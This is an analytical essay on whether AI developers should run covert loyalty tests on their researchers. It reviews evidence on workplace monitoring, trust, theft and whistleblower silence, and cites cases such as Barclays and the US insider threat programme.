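Psychologists have studied electronic monitoring at work since the 1980s, and two teams have pooled the results. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2020) combined 73 samples totalling 17,512 people. *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction, stress, performance* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) combined 70 samples from 63 studies. Both papers report correlations, which run from −1 to 1, with zero meaning that monitored and unmonitored people did not differ on average. The figures in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

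| Outcome | 2020 review | 2022 review |
|---|---|---|
| Stress | 0.19 (0.15 to 0.23) | 0.11 (0.05 to 0.17) |
| Job satisfaction | −0.02 (−0.12 to 0.08) | −0.10 (−0.16 to −0.04) |
| Performance | 0.05 (−0.01 to 0.12) | −0.01 (−0.06 to 0.03) |
| Misconduct | No separate estimate | 0.09 (0.02 to 0.16) |

Monitored people reported more stress in both reviews. Neither review gives much support to the usual reason for monitoring staff, which is to improve their work. Ravid and colleagues found a small gain in core tasks (0.11), but the enlarged version of their review, published in *Personnel Psychology* in 2023 and covering 94 samples, found no evidence that monitoring improves performance. The two teams searched much the same literature, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent studies would be.

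The misconduct figure matters most to anyone considering covert tests, but it is also the least reliable. It comes from 11 samples and is based on misconduct that employees admitted or co-workers reported, including offences as mild as browsing the internet for pleasure during working hours. All but one of the samples came from real workplaces, where employers may monitor more closely because misconduct is already common. Siegel and colleagues added this outcome after a reviewer suggested it, so it was not in their preregistered plan. The result is therefore weak evidence that monitoring worsens conduct, though it does give reason to doubt that monitoring improves it.

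The correlation between monitoring and stress was 0.16 in field studies and zero in laboratory studies. Siegel and colleagues think laboratory studies understate the effects of monitoring because participants have so little at stake. In one experiment they mention, undergraduates put wooden pegs in a box for five minutes, and in another they made paper aeroplanes. But the field studies may overstate the effect, because many took place in call centres, where monitoring tends to come with scripts and targets that can themselves cause stress.

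Few of these studies involve highly skilled professionals. One exception is a field experiment by Gosnell and colleagues (2020) on airline captains, who cut their fuel use, especially when given a target. Fuel is easy to measure, though, and a captain can save it without thinking the airline doubts their honesty. An AI researcher who learns about a fake bribe will probably find it harder to avoid that conclusion.

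The stress result applies best to a programme that staff have been told about in general terms, because they would know that any stranger might be a tester. Employees who do not know about a secret programme have no reason to worry until a tester contacts them. The contact itself may worry them a great deal, but none of the pooled studies measured anything like it.

### What a correlation of 0.1 means in practice

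If monitoring has a correlation of 0.1 with stress, it accounts for about 1% of the variation in stress between people (0.1² = 0.01). The effect looks a little larger when individuals are compared. Suppose a company monitors half its staff. The average monitored employee is then about 0.2 standard deviations more stressed than the average unmonitored one, a difference too small for a manager to notice by walking round the office. If one employee were picked at random from each half, the monitored one would be the more stressed about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if monitoring made no difference.

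Siegel and colleagues warn against dismissing effects of this size, because people may be monitored for hours a day over many years. Their argument is reasonable for a call centre, but it applies to a covert test, which is over in weeks, only if employees keep thinking about the test afterwards.

A small rise in average misconduct can also produce a larger proportional rise in serious misconduct. Suppose misconduct follows a bell curve, and 1 in 100 unmonitored employees does something serious. A correlation of 0.09 implies a shift of about 0.18 standard deviations, which would raise that figure to about 1.6 in 100, or from five serious offenders to eight in a company of 500. This illustration assumes that monitoring causes the extra misconduct and that all misconduct lies on one scale. The second assumption may be wrong, because an employee who wastes an extra half hour because of a camera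 may be no more likely to sell the model weights.

The link between monitoring and misconduct also differs between workplaces. Siegel and colleagues estimated that the true correlation varies across studies with a standard deviation of 0.16, almost twice the average correlation. If the correlations follow a bell curve, monitoring would go with less misconduct in about 29% of settings. A developer that knew only the average could not tell whether monitoring went with more or less misconduct in its own workplace.

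The details of the monitoring explain some of these differences. Ravid and colleagues found that more invasive monitoring went with worse attitudes (−0.17) and worse performance (−0.22). They counted monitoring as more invasive if it recorded more kinds of behaviour, recorded individuals instead of groups, or gave people less control over it. People who had more control over the monitoring took a better view of it and of their work (0.24). In a survey of 190 student workers, Jeske and Santuzzi (2015, *Monitoring what and how*) similarly found that close monitoring, such as by cameras or recorded chats and phone calls, went with lower job satisfaction and weaker emotional commitment to the employer.

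On this evidence, a covert test is among the most invasive forms of scrutiny. It follows one person inside and outside the office, and that person has no say in when it happens or what the tester records. It does have a definite purpose, which may make its effect on attitudes less negative. Monitoring tended to go with worse attitudes when employers gave no reason for it (−0.27), and with very slightly better ones when it was for safety or record-keeping (0.05). However, each figure comes from only three samples, and the interval around −0.27 includes zero.

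### How control can backfire

These averages mix the effects of distrust with those of pressure, boredom and lost privacy. Kosfeld and Falk (2006), in *The Hidden Costs of Control*, devised an experiment that comes closer to isolating distrust. Students played a game in anonymous pairs. One player, the agent, started with 120 points, and the other, the principal, started with none. The agent chose how many points, x, to give up, and the principal received twice that number:

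- The agent's payoff is 120 − x.
- The principal's payoff is 2x.

Before the agent chose x, the principal could impose a minimum of 5, 10 or 20 points, depending on the version of the game, or leave the agent free to give nothing. Agents who care only about their own points will give nothing if they are free and exactly the minimum if they are not. A principal who expects such an agent should therefore always impose the minimum.

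Most principals did not impose the minimum, and most of them were right not to. When the minimum was 10 points, agents gave an average of about 23 if it was not imposed and 17.5 if it was, so a principal who imposed it earned about 11 points less. The loss was larger when the minimum was only 5. The average then fell from about 25 to 12, because such a low minimum offended generous agents and got very little out of selfish ones. Most of the agents who reacted badly said afterwards that they had taken the minimum as a sign of distrust and a restriction on their freedom to choose.

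Whether control helps depends on how many agents are selfish. Suppose a share s of agents are selfish and give 10 points under a minimum of 10 and nothing otherwise, while the rest give 30 points when trusted and 20 when controlled. On average, control gains 10s points per agent from the selfish ones and loses 10(1 − s) from the others, so it raises the average contribution only if more than half the agents are selfish. Few AI developers can believe that of their researchers. But every point counts equally in the game, whereas a developer may care far more about preventing one theft than about losing a little goodwill from several hundred people.

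Later experiments weakened the original finding. Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner (2012), in *Hidden Costs of Control*, repeated the versions with minimums of 5 and 10 points four times, with 476 students in total. Some agents again gave less when controlled, but the losses were mostly smaller than in the original experiment and usually did not cancel what the principal gained from the minimum. The hidden cost therefore seems real but modest, and a company would be unwise to assume that it outweighs every benefit of control.

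Other economists found that the hidden cost disappeared when the minimum applied to both players instead of only the agent. A developer could imitate this by including its executives and security team among the people a fake recruiter might approach. There is also a security reason to include them, since they have extensive access. It is unclear whether researchers would find this reassuring, because a chief executive who approved the programme can at least expect a test.

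Unlike people subjected to a covert test, the agents in the game always knew what the principal had decided, so they were reacting to open distrust. On this evidence, a covert test that remains secret should not reduce effort or goodwill. The experiment is therefore most relevant to what happens after staff find out, and to programmes that give staff general notice of testing. It also involved no lies. If people give less to a stranger who openly imposes a minimum, they might well react more strongly to an employer who has deceived them for weeks, but the game provides no estimate of the difference.

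### Feeling less responsible

People may behave badly under scrutiny because they resent it. In Siegel and colleagues' version of this explanation, employees see monitoring as a breach of a fair relationship and restore the balance by treating the employer badly in return. The management researcher Chase Thiel and colleagues proposed another explanation, that people who know they are being watched feel less responsible for what they do.

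Thiel and colleagues ran two studies. In the first, a survey, monitored employees more often reported breaking rules. downes.ca's *Monitoring Employees Makes Them More Likely to Break Rules* gives stealing equipment and deliberately working slowly as examples. In the second, an experiment, 200 American employees worked through a series of tasks, and those told they were under electronic surveillance were more likely to cheat, according to Mellor (2022). They were also more likely to say that the person in charge of the surveillance was responsible for their behaviour. Thiel and colleagues concluded that monitoring weakens people's sense of acting for themselves and so makes them more willing to do things they would normally think wrong. The effect was smaller among people who felt that their employer treated them fairly.

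The experiment is better evidence of cause and effect than the survey, because the monitored employees in the survey may have had worse jobs to begin with. But its result may not apply to selling model weights, which could lead to prison, because participants risked nothing by cheating on a short task. The studies also add little to the pooled misconduct figure, because Siegel and colleagues had already included work by Thiel's team in it.

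This mechanism also depends on people knowing that someone is watching. It could operate under general notice if researchers came to see loyalty as the security team's job rather than their own. It gives no reason to expect harm from tests that nobody knows about, or to expect a researcher who has just learned of a test to start cheating, although anger might have that effect.

Research on felt trust examines the opposite case, in which employees believe that their managers trust them. In *Trust That Binds*, Salamon and Robinson (2008) followed 88 retail stores over time. Where staff felt trusted, they came to accept more responsibility for the store's performance, and sales and customer service improved. This sense of responsibility accounted for the link between felt trust and sales. The finding fits Thiel's explanation well, but managers may simply trust people more in stores that are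 already doing well. Following the stores over time reduces that problem but does not remove it.

Being trusted can also be a burden. Baer and colleagues (2015), in *Uneasy Lies the Head That Bears the Trust*, studied 219 London bus drivers and found that those who felt trusted were prouder, but also had heavier workloads and worried more about their reputations, which left them more exhausted. A researcher with sole control of something as valuable as a frontier model might be glad to share that responsibility with a second approver, but seems less likely to welcome a fake consultant.

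### Employees who cheat when checks are relaxed

The evidence so far suggests that scrutiny does little good and some harm. But two studies of real workplaces found substantial benefits, and one of them involved secrecy.

*Monitoring, Motivation and Management* (Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues, 2002) reports an experiment at an American telemarketing company whose employees phoned people to ask for donations to non-profit organisations. The study included 768 employees, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Rational Cheaters vs. Intrinsic Motivators*. They earned more when they reported more pledges, which gave them a reason to invent some. To discourage this, the company rang back a sample of the supposed donors and told employees when it found a false report. During the experiment, it secretly changed how many of the false reports it told them about, while keeping a fuller count for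 itself, so employees thought it was checking more in some places and less in others.

When checks seemed to become rarer, a significant fraction of the employees cheated more. This fits what Nagin and colleagues call the "rational cheater" model, in which people weigh the gain from cheating against the chance of detection. But a substantial proportion did not change their behaviour at all. Innovation Growth Lab's summary of the trial reports that those who took advantage tended to see the employer as unfair or uncaring, and that the two groups' responses differed by 78%, measured by the ratio of false pledges to genuine ones.

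This study is the closest of these to a covert loyalty test. The employees were doing their normal jobs for their normal pay and faced a real temptation, and their employer was misleading them about the risk of giving in. A security chief could fairly take it as evidence that some apparently loyal people are loyal partly because someone is checking, and no survey would have identified them.

The experiment can be reconciled with the hidden costs of control and with Frey's argument that close checking drives out loyalty. If Frey were right, lighter checks should have made at least some employees more honest, but the company hid what it was doing, so nobody could take them as a gesture of trust. The experiment shows how people respond to a lower risk of detection when their employer sends no message along with it, while Kosfeld and Falk's game shows how they respond to the message. A developer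 that announced a testing programme would increase the perceived risk and send the message at the same time.

If employees cheat more when they think their employer is unfair, a programme that struck them as unfair could increase the cheating it was meant to deter. But the causation might run the other way, because people who cheat have a motive to decide that their employer deserves it. Nagin and colleagues varied the checks but not the fairness, so their experiment cannot show which causes which. People may also approach espionage quite differently from false pledges, which are small, repeated offences that an employee can easily excuse. Espionage is rarer and has far greater consequences.

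### Theft in restaurants

Pierce, Snow and McAfee (2015), in *Cleaning House*, found clearer benefits in 392 restaurants belonging to five companies. The companies installed software that searched sales records for signs of theft by staff. A waiter might, for example, cancel a drink sale on the till and keep the customer's cash. Theft fell afterwards, and revenue rose by about 7%, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *IT monitoring effective in deterring restaurant fraud*.

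The restaurants adopted the software at different times, so Pierce and colleagues could compare the change in each one with the change over the same period in restaurants that did not yet have it. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the influence of anything that affected all the restaurants at once, such as a good summer. The comparison would be misleading if companies had installed the software just as a restaurant was about to improve for some other reason, but Pierce and colleagues argue that the timing was close to accidental.

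The theft that the software could identify fell by only about $108 a week per restaurant, while revenue rose by nearly $3,000 a week, so most of the gain must have had another source. Some of it may have come from a fall in theft that the software could not detect. But staff also seem to have put more effort into selling, perhaps because a waiter who can no longer steal has to earn more in tips. The improvement came mainly from the same people behaving differently, not from dishonest staff leaving. Pierce and colleagues concluded that misconduct depends partly on how managers run a workplace, not only on the morals of the people in it.

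This result supports monitoring more than it supports covert tests. The software checked every sale, so a thief risked detection on every shift. The nearest equivalent at an AI developer is a system that logs every attempt to copy model weights. If a company instead staged one bribe for every ten real ones, a researcher who took a bribe would face a much smaller risk of being caught, and most researchers would never be offered either kind. Restaurant staff could also earn money legitimately by working harder, whereas a researcher who gives up the idea of selling weights for $500,000 has no obvious way to earn that much through extra work. The study measured sales and theft but not trust, so it does not show whether staff resented the software.

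Monitoring reduced theft in restaurants but was associated with slightly more misconduct in Siegel and colleagues' review. The two findings concern different behaviour. The restaurant software recorded the offence it was meant to stop, whereas the surveys in the review covered a wide range of misconduct, most of which no employer could easily record. Siegel and colleagues cite a study by Stanton and Julian (2002) in which people concentrated on the parts of their work that were under scrutiny and neglected the rest. Monitoring might therefore stop waiters from stealing drinks but also make them less inclined to help each other clear tables.

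The second effect could do a laboratory more harm. A researcher who expects fake recruiters can become extremely careful with strangers and still stop doing small things that nobody checks, such as reading a colleague's draft or mentioning an odd result in someone else's experiment. Ravid and colleagues examined contextual performance, which includes helping others, and found no overall effect of monitoring on it (−0.01, with an interval from −0.12 to 0.11). More invasive monitoring tended to go with lower contextual performance (−0.19), but that estimate comes from four samples and its interval also includes zero.

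### Monitoring with and without advance notice

A company that decides to test its staff must also decide whether to tell them. In *Watching the Detectives*, Hovorka-Mead, Ross and colleagues (2002) compared how student employees in seasonal jobs reacted to electronic monitoring with and without advance notice. Those who had notice thought the monitoring fairer and were more inclined to return to the same employer.

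The students had little to lose by going elsewhere the next summer, and those who said they intended to return may not have done so. AI researchers have much more money at stake in their jobs but also much better alternatives, so they could react more strongly or less. The students' employer was also only recording them, rather than testing their loyalty. Still, if people who stay for a single season care about being given notice, those who have worked at a company for several years presumably do too.

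Ravid and colleagues also found, across 13 samples containing 3,559 people, that more transparency about monitoring correlated with better attitudes (0.24, with an interval from 0.10 to 0.39). Their measure of transparency ran from telling workers nothing about the monitoring to telling them everything, including its purpose and timing. The correlation is more than twice the size of the effects that Siegel and colleagues found for monitoring itself. An employee picked from an open workplace would have a better attitude than one picked from a secretive workplace about 64% of the time, assuming equal numbers of each.

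| Outcome | Correlation with transparency | 95% interval | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job satisfaction | 0.38 | 0.05 to 0.71 | 4 |
| Feeling that the employer is supportive | 0.37 | 0.07 to 0.66 | 5 |
| Commitment to the employer | 0.29 | 0.06 to 0.52 | 6 |
| Perceived fairness | 0.22 | 0.04 to 0.41 | 8 |
| Performance | 0.10 | −0.06 to 0.25 | 5 |

The intervals are wide, and the benefits for performance are uncertain. There were too few studies to show whether notice makes monitoring less stressful. Employers who are open about monitoring may also be better employers in other ways, which would make transparency look more beneficial than it is in any study that did not assign it at random. Even so, this is the most consistent pattern in the research, and it matches the students' reactions.

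The evidence does not show that secret scrutiny always does more harm than open scrutiny. People who never learn about monitoring cannot rate its fairness, so researchers in every study of the question have to tell participants something eventually. These studies compare people who heard early or in detail with people who heard late or heard very little. They therefore measure the harm secrecy does once people learn of the monitoring. If people never learn of it, the secrecy may not reduce their trust at all.

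General notice of covert tests would also give staff less information than the notice in these studies did. Staff who hear that their phone calls will be recorded from Monday know what to expect, but those who hear that some of the strangers they meet this year may be working for the security team know only to expect deception. Such a warning is more open than silence, but nobody knows how much of the benefit of transparency it keeps. The content of the lie may also matter. Companies routinely tell staff to expect fake phishing emails, yet GoDaddy, an American internet company, had to apologise in 2020 after one of its tests promised employees a Christmas bonus.

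The choice between secrecy and notice therefore depends largely on how likely staff are to discover the tests. If discovering secret tests would damage their trust twice as much as an announcement would, secrecy does less damage on average only when the chance of discovery is below 50%. If discovery would do four times as much damage, the chance has to be below 25%.

A large programme would be hard to keep under either limit. If each test independently has a 1% chance of exposing the programme, a company that runs 100 tests a year has a 63% chance of exposure in the first year (1 − 0.99^100) and a 95% chance within three. With only ten tests a year, the chance would be about 10% in the first year and 39% after five. The 1% is invented and may be too low, since curious employees talk to each other and several might compare notes about the same consultant. A programme small enough to stay secret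 would test too few people for the company to learn much about its workforce.

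## How fake approaches could silence whistleblowers

Even if covert tests did little damage to trust on average, they could still be dangerous if they silenced the few employees who have seen something alarming. Suppose a researcher at an AI developer finds that a new model behaves dangerously in testing, and managers decide to release it anyway. A week later, a man who says he is from a newspaper phones to ask whether the researcher has any worries about the release. He may be a journalist, but one of the researcher's colleagues spent a month talking to a fake consultant who worked for the security team, and the researcher wonders whether this man does too.

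### How suspicion can outweigh a good reason to speak

Let q be the researcher's own estimate of the chance that the call is a test. Suppose a genuine report is worth 10 to the researcher, who wants to prevent harm, and retaliation afterwards would cost 4 on average. If the call is a test, the warning never leaves the company and the researcher loses 20, mainly by losing the job. Staying silent counts as zero. Speaking up therefore gains 6 if the caller is genuine and loses 20 if he is not, so it pays only if:

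6(1 − q) > 20q

The researcher will therefore speak only if q, the probability that the caller is a tester, is below 6/26, or about 23%. A researcher who puts that probability at one in four will keep quiet, even though the caller is three times as likely to be a journalist as a tester.

These values are invented, and changing them moves the threshold a good deal.

| Situation | Speaking up pays if q is below |
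|---|---|
| Original example | 23% |
| Expected retaliation rises from 4 to 8 | 9% |
| The report is worth 20 instead of 10 | 44% |
| Talking to a tester costs 5 instead of 20 | 55% |
| Staying silent costs the researcher 3 in guilt | 35% |

Where people who speak up usually suffer for it, a little suspicion is enough to silence them. The 9% threshold for silencing them happens to equal the share of fake offers that would deter an employee from risking $5 million for a $500,000 bribe. So if staff in such a company were as suspicious of journalists as of recruiters, any programme large enough to deter thieves would silence whistleblowers too. In the original example, a programme could deter thieves without silencing whistleblowers if staff put the chance of a test between 9% and 23%, but managers would have to find out what staff believed.

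As with deterrence, whether researchers stay silent depends on how often they believe such callers are fake, not on how often the company really runs tests. A researcher who guesses that 30% of callers claiming to be journalists are fake will say nothing, even if the company has never posed as one. If the company does pose as journalists and nobody suspects it, researchers will speak freely to the testers, so the tests silence nobody at first. But the employer learns who is worried, and if a researcher who spoke to a tester soon loses their job, colleagues will guess why.

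Few people would make this decision with a formula, and some would report a danger whatever the consequences. The researcher could also hang up and ring the newspaper's main number. If that check exposed four out of five fake journalists, a 30% chance that the caller was fake would fall to about 8% once the caller passed. Or the researcher could choose which journalist to contact, as Hanssen chose his buyers. Fake approaches are therefore most likely to silence hesitant people, who would speak only if somebody asked them.

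One report may be enough to expose a danger. If four people know about it and each has a 50% chance of speaking up, the chance that at least one does is 94%. If fear of tests cut each person's chance to 20%, the overall chance would fall to 59%. Dividing research into compartments protects secrets from spies but leaves fewer people who could raise the alarm. With only two people, the same fear would cut the overall chance from 75% to 36%. These figures hold only if people decide independently, and they might not, because a rumour about fake journalists could reach all of them in the same week.

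### Why testers might pose as journalists

The recruiters that O'Neill and US prosecutors describe mostly posed as business contacts and consultants. There is no known public case of a foreign intelligence service posing as a journalist or safety campaigner to recruit an AI researcher. But the disguise would make sense, because someone angry about a dangerous release may care more about being heard than about being paid. A security chief who wanted realistic tests would eventually have to consider using fake journalists and campaigners, even though these are the people whistleblowers most need to trust.

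A company might also want to know who talks to the press, even if it suspected no foreign involvement. Training slides from the FBI (2014) list leaks to the media as a category of insider threat, alongside careless "spills" of information. An employer that adopted these categories could easily decide that a fake journalist was a fair test.

An approach from a fake journalist would be a much poorer test of loyalty than a staged bribe. An employee might fail it by handing over evidence of danger, which a conscientious person might do after managers had ignored them. The test would therefore mark some of the company's most responsible staff as disloyal.

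Defenders of covert tests can reply that testers could pose only as buyers of secrets, never as journalists or regulators. This would remove much of the problem. An employee worried about a model wants to pass on test results or an account of a meeting, not sell the model's weights, and could usually tell an offer to buy the weights from an inquiry about safety.

The distinction is less clear at the start of an approach. Realistic recruiters do not begin by asking for secrets, so a researcher has to decide how far to trust a friendly stranger before knowing what the stranger wants. An employee who hears about a reward for information also cannot conclude from the money alone that the offer is a trap, because the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 gave external whistleblowers in the United States monetary incentives (Stubben and Welch, 2020, *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing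 Systems*).

To reassure staff, the rule would also have to be public, and they would have to believe it. A company that admits lying to its employees about who some strangers are may struggle to convince them that it never lies about others. An outside auditor who inspected every script could help.

Even if everyone follows the rule, covert tests could still expose whistleblowers. The tests are meant to teach staff to tell security about strangers who ask about confidential work, and those strangers include real journalists. An employee who has learned this may report a journalist's call, and perhaps mention a colleague the journalist seemed to know. To avoid this, a company would have to tell staff that they need not report inquiries about safety, and a spy could exploit that exception.

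### Psychological safety and silence

No known experiment has tested whether surveillance makes employees less willing to report danger, let alone whether fake approaches do. Thiel and colleagues measured cheating and rule-breaking under monitoring, not silence. *Article published* (2025), from the German university FAU, describes a more recent study by Wolff and Niessen in which 886 people considered imaginary monitoring systems. They felt more anxious about being evaluated, and thought their privacy more invaded, when managers could see the data. That supports keeping the results of covert tests away from managers, but it does not show how many people would have withheld a warning.

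The evidence therefore has to be combined from two areas of research. Research on monitoring and control gives some reason to think that staff would feel less safe once they found out about covert tests. A larger body of research examines whether people who feel less safe also speak up less.

Much of the research on psychological safety builds on Edmondson's (1999) field study of 51 teams at a manufacturing company, *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams*. She found that members of teams with more psychological safety showed more "learning behaviour", such as asking for help and discussing mistakes. An AI laboratory needs this from its researchers too, but reporting the chief executive to a regulator takes more courage than admitting a mistake to teammates.

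In a 2017 meta-analysis, Frazier et al. pooled later studies and corrected the correlations for questionnaire unreliability. "Voice" in the table below means speaking up at work with suggestions or concerns.

| Outcome | Correlation with psychological safety | 95% interval | Samples | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voice | 0.31 | 0.26 to 0.35 | 8 | 4,758 |
| Information sharing | 0.52 | 0.40 to 0.63 | 19 | 3,427 |
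| Learning behaviour | 0.62 | 0.51 to 0.73 | 15 | 4,648 |

If both measures follow bell curves, a correlation of 0.31 means that an employee who feels safer than average has about a 60% chance of also speaking up more than average. For information sharing, the chance is about 67%. These links are much stronger than the average effects of monitoring, but some may be inflated. Frazier et al. found that psychological safety correlated at 0.40 with subjective measures of task performance but only 0.07 with objective ones. Published studies also reported stronger links with helpful behaviour at work, which includes speaking up, than unpublished studies did (0.35 against 0.26).

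How often people speak up may also be the wrong thing to measure. In *Distinguishing voice and silence at work*, Sherf, Parke and Isaakyan (2021) argued that silence, or deliberately holding back a concern, is more than a lack of voice. Although a person either speaks or stays silent on any single issue, over several months the same person may make many suggestions and hide one serious worry. In their meta-analysis, the correlation between voice and silence was only −0.15.

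Psych Safety's *Distinguishing Voice and Silence at Work*, a summary for practitioners, gives more of the results from the meta-analysis of 162 papers. Psychological safety accounted for 85% of the predictable variation in silence, but only 28% of that in voice. Voice depended more on perceived impact, the belief that speaking up will change something. A second meta-analysis, *When is silence golden*, also found that psychological safety explained a large share of the predictable variation in silence, though the two analyses probably share many of the same studies.

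A company that introduced covert tests might see no fall in the number of suggestions from its researchers. They could go on arguing about experiments and office rules while keeping quiet about a result that might lead a fake journalist to approach them. To notice the change, the company would have to ask them anonymously whether they were holding anything back.

Sherf and colleagues also followed employees for six months. Feeling unsafe predicted later silence, but not the reverse, which makes it more likely that the lack of safety came first. This research offers only limited evidence about covert tests, because most studies of psychological safety concern a person's own manager or team. A researcher may trust both completely while suspecting every outsider who calls. In that case, fake approaches would harm external whistleblowing more than reports within the team.

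### Fear of retaliation

In the worked example, retaliation lowers the suspicion needed to silence someone. Researchers agree that people fear retaliation, but it is less clear how often this fear stops them from reporting. In *Whistleblowing in Organizations*, Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran (2005) combined 193 correlations from 26 samples, covering 18,781 people. They found that characteristics of the person, the workplace and the wrongdoing were more strongly related to the intention to report than to actual reporting. They also suggested that context best predicts retaliation. One risk they listed was that the public might call a whistleblower a spy, which seems especially likely at a company already looking for spies.

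Many later studies still measure intentions. *Examining Whistleblowing Intention*, a survey of telecommunications workers in Pakistan, found that people were more inclined to stay silent if they expected worse retaliation and more inclined to report if the wrongdoing was serious. Both results fit the worked example. But the workers were predicting their own behaviour without having to risk their jobs.

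Critics have long argued that such predictions reveal little about real whistleblowing. Oelrich (2021), in *Intention without action*, replied that researchers kept repeating this concern with little evidence. Even so, Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran's results are a good reason not to convert survey answers directly into an expected number of missed warnings.

Legal protection may encourage some workers to report misconduct. In *Whistleblower Protections*, a speech to the US Senate, Charles Grassley (2014) cited a finding that 40% of American workers who had reported misconduct said legal protection made them more likely to do so. The figure leaves out workers who stayed silent because they did not trust the protection, and a testing programme would be most likely to affect those workers.

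### What a company loses when staff keep quiet

An employer cannot count the reports it never receives, but it can look at how companies that receive more reports fare. Stubben and Welch examined nearly two million reports made through the internal whistleblowing systems of more than 1,000 publicly traded US companies. Companies with more reports later faced fewer and smaller government fines and serious lawsuits.

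In *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018), the two researchers gave figures from an earlier version of the study, which covered more than 900 companies. Companies whose use of their reporting systems was one standard deviation higher had 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits over the next three years and paid 20.4% less in settlements. That is about $10 million less for a company that would otherwise have paid $50 million.

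Companies with more reports faced fewer lawsuits, even though more reports might be expected to mean more problems. This suggests that reports help managers deal with trouble early. The study cannot prove it, because companies that used their reporting systems more were also older and more profitable, and those with weak governance were less likely to use them actively. Good managers could encourage reports and avoid lawsuits for separate reasons.

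Most of the reports also had little to do with technical danger. In the published version, 54.9% concerned personnel matters such as harassment, while 8.1% concerned workplace safety and 0.7% accounting. A fall in complaints about managers would do an AI developer some harm, but the developer could not tell from it how many warnings about dangerous models it had lost. Lawsuits are also a poor measure of a disaster that has not yet happened.

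Stubben and Welch note that an employee may refuse to report without anonymity, particularly if a supervisor is part of the problem. A covert testing programme could deter these employees, because a researcher who thinks that the company disguises its testers may reasonably doubt its promise not to trace an anonymous report. The earlier version of the study found no evidence that heavier use of internal systems led to more reports to regulators, so an employer has little reason to discourage internal reports for fear that they will lead to external ones.

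### The US insider threat programme

The US government has already had to consider how a search for insider threats might affect whistleblowers. In October 2011 President Obama ordered federal agencies to set up insider threat programmes and created a task force to help them, and minimum standards followed in November 2012. The programmes relied on training and monitoring, and nothing in the public dispute over them suggests that they used fake journalists.

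Grassley, who had spent decades defending whistleblowers, worried that the training would teach officials to treat whistleblowers as threats. In December 2013 he asked the FBI for its materials so he could check. His staff and Senator Patrick Leahy's met FBI officials the following April. According to Grassley, the head of the FBI's programme told them that whistleblowers had to "register" to receive protection, and that investigators would then know to avoid them. The officials walked out after about ten minutes.

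The FBI (2014) described the meeting differently in its log, accusing the Senate staff of "badgering" officials about whistleblowing when the staff had asked for a briefing on insider threats. According to the log, an official said that, as far as he knew, the bureau suspended an insider threat investigation if its subject turned out to be a whistleblower. The FBI later denied that it planned to register whistleblowers, according to the Washington Post report *Intelligence security initiatives have chilling effect on federal whistleblowers, critics say*.

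Investigators cannot leave whistleblowers alone unless they know who the whistleblowers are, but an anonymous whistleblower is safest if nobody knows. If a company promised never to test employees who had raised safety concerns, its security team would need a list of those employees, or would have to submit the names of proposed targets to someone else who held the list. The second arrangement is better, but the person holding the list would still know who had raised concerns.

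Grassley had stronger evidence from the Food and Drug Administration. In his *Statement of Senator Charles E. Grassley* (2014), he told a House committee that the agency's scientists had raised concerns about the safety of certain medical devices with Congress and the president's transition team, and that the agency had put whistleblowers under aggressive surveillance. In the Senate speech he added that the monitoring had captured passwords for personal email, messages to lawyers and confidential communications with Congress.

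In this case, an employer actually monitored people who had raised a safety concern, but the case does not show how many other scientists decided to keep quiet. Grassley accepted that the government could monitor its own computers, and suggested separating whistleblowers' messages from the rest and restricting who could read them. An AI developer could do the same with its logs. Protecting a warning given to a fake journalist would be harder, because the tester who invited it would have heard it before anyone decided that it deserved protection.

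### The anonymous letters at Barclays

The security department at Barclays, a British bank, tried to identify an anonymous critic. In June 2016 a member of the bank's board received a letter signed "John Q. Public". The writer claimed to be a shareholder and criticised the hiring of a senior employee and chief executive Jes Staley's role in it. A few days later a second letter, apparently from a group of employees, raised similar concerns.

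According to the *Final Notice* (2018) from the PRA, one of Britain's two main banking regulators, Staley thought the first letter was a malicious attack by someone outside the bank. He asked Barclays' security department to find the writer. The next day, senior colleagues advised him not to pursue it, and he stopped. In July he wrongly concluded from a conversation with the compliance department that he was free to continue, and told the security department that he had clearance.

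Its contacts in the United States found out when and where someone had bought the postage and how much it cost. The security department then tried to get video footage of the purchase but failed, and never identified the writer. Compliance staff found the allegations about the hiring unsubstantiated.

The PRA and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) fined Staley a total of £642,430 in 2018. The FCA said the regulators had found that he failed to act with due skill, care and diligence, but not that he lacked integrity. In December that year, a New York regulator fined Barclays $15 million (BBC News, *Barclays fined $15m for whistleblowing breach*). The bank also cut Staley's bonus by £500,000.

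The PRA thought that if Staley had succeeded, he would have badly damaged the bank's whistleblowing culture and might have deterred future whistleblowers. The New York regulator went further and said that conduct at the top had created an atmosphere in which employees "might doubt that it was safe" to raise concerns. Both are experienced regulators' judgements about a risk, not measurements of how many people kept quiet.

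The Staley case shows how easily a security department can end up serving an executive with a personal interest in the result. The department had a legitimate role in investigating threats to the bank, and Staley believed he was dealing with one. An executive who believed that a safety complaint was part of a rival's campaign could make the same mistake with a team of covert testers. However, Staley did not use a lure, and banks work under whistleblowing rules that may not apply to an AI developer.

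In August 2016, after the search had failed, Staley asked the security department whether it could try to respond to the writer. The department told him this was not possible. There is no sign that he meant to reply under a false name. But at a company with staff trained to pose as strangers, someone might have suggested doing so.

The regulators required Barclays to report every year until the end of 2020 on how it handled whistleblowing, including any attempt to identify an anonymous whistleblower. An AI developer's board could demand a similar report from its security team, listing every false identity its testers had used.

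## Whistleblowing at AI developers

By late 2026, researchers at leading AI developers had recent reasons to be wary of employers as well as strangers. OpenAI had once threatened to take shares from departing staff who would not promise to stop criticising it, and in October 2026 news broke that it had dismissed three safety researchers, for reasons still in dispute. A loyalty tester would also have found researchers used to discussing sensitive work with outsiders, because AI developers ask independent organisations to test their models and investigate their accidents. A safety researcher may spend hours each week on calls that would look suspicious at a weapons laboratory.

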